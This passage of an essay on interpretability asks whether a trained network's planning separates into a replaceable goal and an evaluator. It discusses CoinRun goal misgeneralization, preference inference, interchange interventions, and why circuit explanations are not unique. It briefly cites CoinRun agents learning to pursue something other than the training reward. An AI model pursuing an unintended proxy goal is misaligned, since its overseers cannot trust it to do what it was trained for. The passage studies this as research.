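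Varying where a reward appears is therefore different from varying what earns it. Goal misgeneralization in CoinRun became much rarer when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level. These agents had learned the intended goal, but it was still their only goal. Nothing in their training encouraged them to store "coin" where an engineer could replace it with "key".

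The goals should also vary independently of the situation. An agent that always seeks coins in desert levels and keys in ice levels can learn one routine for each kind of level. If either goal can occur in the same level, the agent needs information about the goal that it can combine with what it knows about the level. Brown and Young's results suggest mixing the goals from the beginning, because goals learned one after another interfere with each other.

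The more goals an agent has, the more it must learn if each goal gets its own routine. An agent that has to fetch objects in 10 shapes and 10 colours could learn 100 routines, or it could learn to recognise 20 features and use one method of navigation. With two or three goals, separate routines add little to what it must learn. But even with many goals, training may not find the shared solution. The LSTM that Csordás and colleagues studied learned addition twice when it could have reused one adder.

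Long goals with several stages should also help, because an agent can reach immediate goals without knowing much about its environment. Wide variation in what is valuable would also make errors in the agent's model serious, as in the example of the two rooms.

However the network is trained, the choice of test goals can decide the result. The animal with two stored routes would pass a test with the goals (1, 0) and (0, 1) and appear able to plan for either. It would fail only at a goal like (1, 1), whose best route was not the best for any goal it had trained on. A test of whether a network's planning survives a change of goal should include such goals.

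## Could a different split fit the same network equally well?

Different combinations of goal and planner can produce the same behaviour, and different algorithms can match the same activations. A researcher who finds search and evaluation in a network may therefore have found only one of several divisions that fit, and how many others fit depends on what counts as a match. An experimenter who tries to change a network's goal, however, assumes that the network has one goal and one way of planning for it.

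### Three reasons to drink tea

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied how much we can learn about an agent's preferences from its behaviour. They describe the agent with a policy $\pi$, a reward function $R$ that gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1, and a planner $p$. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the agent's skill and all of its biases. A pair $(p,R)$ fits the agent if

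$$p(R)=\pi.$$

Suppose an agent always chooses tea over coffee. At least three pairs fit:

| Agent | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, likes tea | 1 | 0 | Picks the highest reward |
| Anti-rational, dislikes tea | −1 | 0 | Picks the lowest reward |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Always picks tea, out of habit |

Watching the agent in more situations doesn't help. If it switches to coffee when tea costs more than £3, we can add the price to the first agent's rewards, reverse the sign of those rewards for the second agent, and give the third a slightly longer habit. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every possible state, every reward function still fits, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward and always return $\pi$.

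The difference matters to anyone who acts on the agent's behalf, because the first agent would want tea and the second would want coffee. Without further assumptions, any policy a helper follows will have at least half the maximum possible regret under some reward function that fits the agent.

The same ambiguity applies to Shannon's chess program, where the planner is the minimax search and the reward is the scoring function $f$. Another program could score positions by $-f$, assume that the opponent wants the highest score, and choose the move with the lowest. It would value move A in the earlier example at −3 and move B at −1, so it would play A, as the original program does. But this program separates search from scoring in the same place, and an engineer who noticed the sign could replace its scoring function just as easily. The habit is a more serious alternative because it corresponds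 to Shannon's dictionary, which has no scoring function to replace.

### Why simplicity doesn't pick the right pair

We might hope to rule out the strange pairs by preferring the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by $K$, the length of the shortest program that produces something. Applying a planner to a reward function takes only a few lines of code, and so does turning a policy into a habit. For any pair that fits, and for some small constant $c$,

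$$K(\pi)\le K(p,R)+c,\qquad K(\text{habit},0)\le K(\pi)+c.$$

The habit is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits. Reversing the signs of a planner and its reward function also takes only a few symbols, so we can't use simplicity to tell an agent's preferences from their opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a person's true pair is much more complex than the habit. It would have to specify details such as how much an irrelevant number changes what the person will pay for chocolate, and which of their purchases are mistakes. They offer this as a conjecture, and it is less convincing for a chess program. The shortest description of the moves that Shannon's program makes in $10^{43}$ positions is probably the program itself. The true pair would then be about as simple as the habit, so we still couldn't identify it by simplicity alone. But that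 shortest description would contain the search and the scoring function, so we could find them by reading the code.

Counting running time as well as length doesn't break the tie, because following a habit takes no longer than computing the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex doesn't break it either, because we could treat the agent as indifferent in some states and rational in the rest, and adjust the proportions until the two were equally complex.

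Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", which link behaviour to preferences and can't come from observation alone. One such assumption might be that people who grimace while drinking tea dislike it. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes learning the link from cases where the rewards are known. This is harder with trained networks, because engineers know the training reward but the network may have learned to pursue something else, as the CoinRun agents did.

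Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker player called Alice to show that looking inside the agent can help. Alice has a very strong hand and must decide whether to fold or call, which ends the hand and pays the winner. She might want to win money, or she might want her opponent, Bob, to win because she is attracted to him. One possible program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. Another estimates her chance of winning from Bob's confident manner and calls if it is below 50%. Both programs call on this hand, but their code shows opposite preferences.

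This works only if the variable called "chance of winning" really represents the chance of winning. A trained network has no variable names, so researchers have to propose what its activations represent and then test the proposal.

### Swapping activations between two runs

Causal abstraction is the most developed theory of such tests. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if we can match the algorithm's variables to parts of the network so that changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching part.

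Suppose a toy planner chooses between two moves, A and B. In every position, one move wins material and the other improves king safety. The planner receives a position and an instruction, "material" or "safety". It calculates two variables, the goal and the move that wins material. It plays that move if the goal is material, and the other move if the goal is safety.

Suppose a network gives the same answers as this program, and we think certain neurons carry its goal. An interchange intervention tests this as follows:

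1. Run the program and the network on a first input, where the instruction is "material" and move A wins material. Both play A.
2. Run them on a second input, where the instruction is "safety" and move B wins material. Both play A again, because A is now the safe move.
3. Return the program to the first input, but set its goal to the one from the second. The goal is now safety and A still wins material, so it plays B.
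4. Return the network to the first input, but overwrite the supposed goal neurons with their activations from the second. If the network also plays B, it passes.

Both original runs ended in A, so copying only the network's answer would have produced A. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the program and the network give the same answer. The swap is the same operation as the activation patching Jenner and colleagues used on Leela, but here an explicit algorithm determines the expected result of each swap.

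A network may spread each variable over many neurons, so researchers often apply a one-to-one map $\phi$ to a layer's activations $h$, swap some of the resulting coordinates, and convert back:

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\text{swap}[\phi(h_{\text{first}}),\ \phi(h_{\text{second}})]\big).$$

Researchers can train $\phi$ to make the accuracy as high as possible. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe an example with a network that judged whether two pairs of objects had the same relation, meaning that the objects matched in both pairs or differed in both. The proposed algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers could not match its variables to groups of neurons, but they could after rotating the activations.

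### Thousands of explanations for a tiny network

An explanation can score perfectly without being unique. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could check almost every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and calculated XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They searched for explanations in two ways. First, they looked for circuits, parts of the network that still gave every correct answer with the rest removed, and tried to label each neuron in a circuit with a logic gate, such as AND or OR. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 consistent labellings each, or about 45,500 explanations in total. Second, they started from an algorithm and looked for places in the network where interchange accuracy was perfect. They tried only two algorithms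 and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

One neuron can have several labels. Suppose a neuron adds the two inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes OR if we count any activation above 0.5 as "on", and AND if we set the threshold at 1.5. The labels also have to be consistent with the rest of the network. If the only other neuron computes AND, we must label the first one OR, because two AND neurons couldn't distinguish the input (0, 0) from (1, 0), which need different answers. But if the network also contains a duplicate of the first neuron, we can consistently label one copy AND and the other OR.

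No network had exactly one labelled circuit. When Méloux and colleagues increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first method and from 8 to 3,700 for the second.

XOR is an extreme case because its two binary inputs have only four combinations, which gives the tests few chances to rule out explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, but it did not fall significantly further beyond four gates. A network that plans has to handle far more situations, but it also has many more parts. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone, though many of these may differ only in connections that hardly matter.

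For our question, whether the explanations disagree about the split matters more than how many there are. XOR can be calculated from OR and AND, or from "only the first input is 1" and "only the second input is 1". These two algorithms share no intermediate results. Similarly, one explanation of a network might include a separate evaluator while another has none. Méloux and colleagues did not study such a case.

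### Spare parts are not rival algorithms

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) reports similar results for three language models with roughly one to two billion parameters. The models answered questions that take two steps. In one, the model has to work out that the main character of *The Lion King* is Simba before it can give the answer, Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question whose answer is the intermediate step, such as Simba. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer to the correct one. Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

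Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. A few neurons were often enough to change the answer, and in 17 of the 28 cases two subsets with no neurons in common each changed it. A researcher who had found only one of them might have called it "the" Simba circuit. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists the step from finding a circuit to claiming it is the only one as one of the field's common gaps between evidence and claims.

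However, when two groups of components can each do a job, the network may contain both, so they are not necessarily rival explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) discusses a network with two parallel pathways, either of which is sufficient. A circuit with only one of the pathways passes the usual test, whichever pathway it is. Researchers can identify the full arrangement if they also test what each component does by itself. A planner with two evaluators would be like the LSTM that learned addition twice, and its split would still be definite.

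The choice of intervention can also change the result. In another of Yavuz's experiments, a smaller model answered questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero lowered its preference for the right answer by 27%, but replacing their activations with those from other questions made almost no difference. The activations were nearly constant across questions, so later layers seemed to depend on them but not to get information about a particular city from them. Setting a supposed evaluator's neurons to zero could damage a chess network's play for the same reason, even if those neurons contained no scores.

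### Any algorithm can match, given a flexible enough map

More interventions do not help if the map between network and algorithm can be as complicated as we like. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that any algorithm with the same outputs as a network is then a perfect match for it, at least for swaps between activations that real inputs produce. The theorem has five assumptions:

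- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and chess positions are.
- No layer loses information about the input.
- From every layer, suitable activations can produce any of the network's outputs.
- The network has enough neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one left over in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer to every input.

Suppose a network has memorised the toy planner's answers and never calculates which move wins material. Its activations still identify the position and the instruction. A flexible map can recover both, compute the goal and the move that wins material, and put each in its own coordinate. When we swap the goal, the inverse map computes what the toy planner would now play and outputs activations that make the network play it. The network therefore passes every test even though all the planning happens in the map.

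The proof builds such a map one layer at a time. At each layer, the spare coordinates carry the information later layers need, so a perfect match up to one layer can be extended to the next. The result implies that a dictionary of chess moves, stored in a network that meets the assumptions, would match a minimax program with a separate scoring function.

Sutter and colleagues also trained flexible maps, and the results went beyond the theorem. On a task that compares pairs of objects, the maps reached over 80% accuracy on a small network with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%. In another task, a language model reads about two people and has to predict which of them received something. The maps were almost perfect for models with random weights, which can't do this task at all, so the maps must have learned the solution themselves.

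Training may not find a perfect map even if one exists. One algorithm tested on the pairs task stayed near 50% with every kind of map, probably because even the most flexible maps were too small.

### Limiting the map

The obvious response is to allow only simple maps, usually linear ones such as rotations, as most researchers already do. In the largest language model that Sutter and colleagues tested, linear maps matched almost perfectly only late in training, at roughly the time the model learned the task. An eight-layer non-linear map matched almost perfectly throughout training, so its score could not be used to tell what the model had learned.

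One argument for linear maps is that if a simple linear readout can recover a quantity, later parts of the network can probably use it easily too. But some small networks store information non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues say they find it intuitive that the linear results are more trustworthy but can't justify this formally.

The choice between linear and non-linear maps affects whether the Sokoban network counts as keeping its plan separate from its evaluation. In that network, a single activation shows both that a move is in the plan and how strongly the network favours it. A linear map can't turn that one number into independent variables for the plan and the rating, but a non-linear map can. Suppose the map counts any activation above 0.5 as "in the plan" and rates the move by how far the activation is along the range from 0.5 to 1. An activation of 0.93 then means "in the plan, with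 a rating of 0.86". Changing it to 0.6 lowers the rating to 0.2 and keeps the move in the plan.

We could instead penalize complexity in the map and prefer matches that need only simple maps. A map that makes a dictionary look like a planner would be complex, since it would have to contain much of the planner. Researchers can estimate how much of a match comes from the map by training the same kind of map on a network with random weights. But we would have to choose how to measure complexity. An arbitrary rotation of 256 activations has 32,640 adjustable angles, while cubing every activation has no adjustable numbers. Cubing is much simpler by that count, although a rule that allowed only linear maps would forbid it. Armstrong and Mindermann's measure of simplicity has a similar problem, because the length of a program depends on the programming language.

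### Testing on new inputs

A map that has only memorised its training examples should fail on new ones. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, its accuracy was low. Testing a map on new chess positions would reveal many artificial matches between a chess network and a search algorithm. It would not detect the problem if the map contained a complete chess program, because such a map would work in new positions even if the network were a dictionary.

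A more informative test may be whether the algorithm predicts what the unmodified network does in unfamiliar situations. Geiger and colleagues use the example of a child who can tell whether two shapes and two faces are alike in the same way. If the child has learned the general algorithm, we would expect them to manage with arrows too. Similarly, suppose we train a network on the instruction "material" in every kind of position but on "safety" only in the middle game. If the network calculates its goal separately, it should have a good chance of choosing safe moves in the endgame. If it relies on a dictionary, it would have no entry for that combination. This test doesn't use a map, so the map can't influence the result.

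The test has limits too. A network could have a separate goal and still fail in the endgame because it had never learned what makes a king safe there. And if it succeeded, we still wouldn't know where the goal was stored.

### Combining several tests

Méloux and colleagues suggest that no single criterion may be enough to choose between explanations. In their experiments, preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. They discuss requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, and checking it against several independent kinds of evidence.

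This can settle some disagreements about search and evaluation. For example, we can describe Shannon's program as searching two moves deep and scoring with $f$, or as searching one move deep and scoring with $g$, the lowest value of $f$ after any reply. Interventions can show whether a network calculates a score for each reply. In the earlier example, the replies to move A score 3 and 5, and move B is worth 1. If we replace the 3 with a 0, A is worth 0 and the program switches to B. A network that never represents the individual replies has no activation we could use to make this change with a simple map.

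But a network that passes this test also passes the test for the simpler description, because we can still swap the value of a whole move. Both descriptions are then correct, though they place the border between search and evaluation at different depths. More tests can't rule out either one in favor of the other, because the two descriptions make no conflicting predictions about what the network does. An engineer would use the first description to replace $f$ and the second to replace $g$.

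### Comparing families of explanations

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) finds that language models with about a billion parameters perform the same task through different mechanisms, and compares this to the different proteins that let vertebrates and octopuses see. It recommends studying the whole class of solutions instead of looking for a single explanation. Two networks that play equally well may likewise differ in whether they separate search from evaluation.

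Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, count two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To compare two networks without explaining either, they make variants of each by changing components that don't affect the task. Then they check whether a network's activations are closer to those of its own variants or to those of the other network. Their congruity score is 1 if both outcomes are equally common and 0 if each network is always closer to its own variants.

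They tested the method on networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs for this by hand, four that sorted the list first and two that looked for duplicates by counting. Average congruity was 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between the two types. On the task of predicting who received something, average congruity was 0.13 between two families of language models that earlier researchers had found to use different circuits, and 0.73 and 0.92 within the families.

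Researchers could use this approach to compare a trained planner with hand-built networks, some with a separate evaluator and some without. A high score would be evidence that the planner belonged to one group, but it would not show where its evaluator was. The method also measures similarity up to a linear transformation, so it still depends on a choice of maps. Sun and Toneva's definition of equivalence depends on a chosen level of detail. The descriptions of Shannon's program that use $f$ and $g$ are the same explanation at a coarse level but different explanations at a finer one.

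### What has to be fixed

The question "does this network contain a separate goal?" becomes definite once we specify an algorithm with a separate goal, the maps we allow, the inputs we care about and the interventions we will make. We also need the variables to occupy different parts of the mapped activations. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a network and an algorithm can agree perfectly under interventions without this telling us where each variable is. For a set of inputs $X$ and interventions $I$, we can then ask whether some allowed map $\phi$ satisfies

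$$\text{network}_{\phi,i}(x)=\text{algorithm}_i(x)\quad\text{for every } x\in X,\ i\in I.$$

Either such a map exists or it doesn't, though it may be hard to find. For a graded measure, we can use the largest share of cases in which the two sides agree.

A circuit like one that Geiger and colleagues discuss shows how much each choice matters. A network could give the same answers as the toy planner but store different things. One neuron could hold the move that wins material and another the network's final choice, with the output depending only on the second neuron. Would this network contain a separate goal?

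| Maps | Inputs | Swaps | Separate goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | All | All | No |
| Linear | All | All | No |
| Any one-to-one map | All | All | Yes |
| Single neurons | Only positions where A wins material | All | Yes |
| Single neurons | All | Only between runs on the same position | Yes |

Single neurons fail in the first row because changing the material neuron has no effect on the output, although it would change the toy planner's move. Linear maps fail because the output depends on whether two things match, which a sum of two separate contributions can't reproduce. An unrestricted map succeeds by defining the goal as "material" whenever the stored choice is the move that wins material, and as "safety" otherwise. It derives the goal from the choice, as an observer might do after assuming that the tea drinker is rational.

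In the fourth row, A always wins material, so choosing A always goes with the goal "material", and the neuron that stores the choice behaves exactly like a goal. In the last row, copying the choice from another run on the same position has the same effect as copying the goal. An experimenter who ran only these tests would conclude that the network has a separate goal, and would be wrong about what happens in other positions. This is why the second input in the earlier interchange test differed in both position and instruction.

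### Are these choices arbitrary?

Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a version of this problem when they argued that, under a loose enough definition, physical systems implement computations trivially. David Chalmers replied that a system must also have parts whose causal relations mirror those of the computation. Geiger and colleagues treat Sutter and colleagues' theorem as a stronger version of the old argument, because it holds even when a system meets Chalmers's requirement.

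They accept the conclusion in a weak sense. If a complicated map lets us control a network as though it were running an algorithm, they accept that the network implements that algorithm. But they argue that not every such implementation explains much. A good explanation should help us predict what a network will do with new inputs or after further training, and a map that doesn't reflect how the network works is unlikely to help. They expect the best restrictions on maps to vary between tasks and kinds of agent.

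On this view, our purpose determines which maps, inputs and interventions to allow. An engineer who wants to give a network a new goal can allow any map she can compute without planning, because a map that required planning would add a planner of her own. Her inputs are the situations in which she will use the network, and her interventions are the goals she might want to install. These choices are not arbitrary, and once she has made them, the network either passes or fails.

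Another researcher might want to predict how further training will change the network's goal. That depends on which changes gradient descent can make easily, and some of these may be hard for the engineer to make by editing activations. The engineer and the researcher could therefore split the same network differently, and both could be right.

Some choices still lack a good justification. Nobody has shown exactly how complex a map can be before it performs the computation attributed to the network, and any required level of accuracy is partly a convention. Researchers can at least state these choices. *Position* (2026), a paper about causal claims in interpretability, recommends disclosing the assumptions behind each method. For activation patching, these include that the patched components account for every causal pathway and that patching doesn't activate a normally dormant one. Researchers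 can also repeat a test with stricter and looser limits on the map. If a network seems to have a separate evaluator under rotations and under all moderately skewed linear maps, the exact limit matters little. If the evaluator appears only with an eight-layer map that works equally well on random weights, the test provides no evidence of one.
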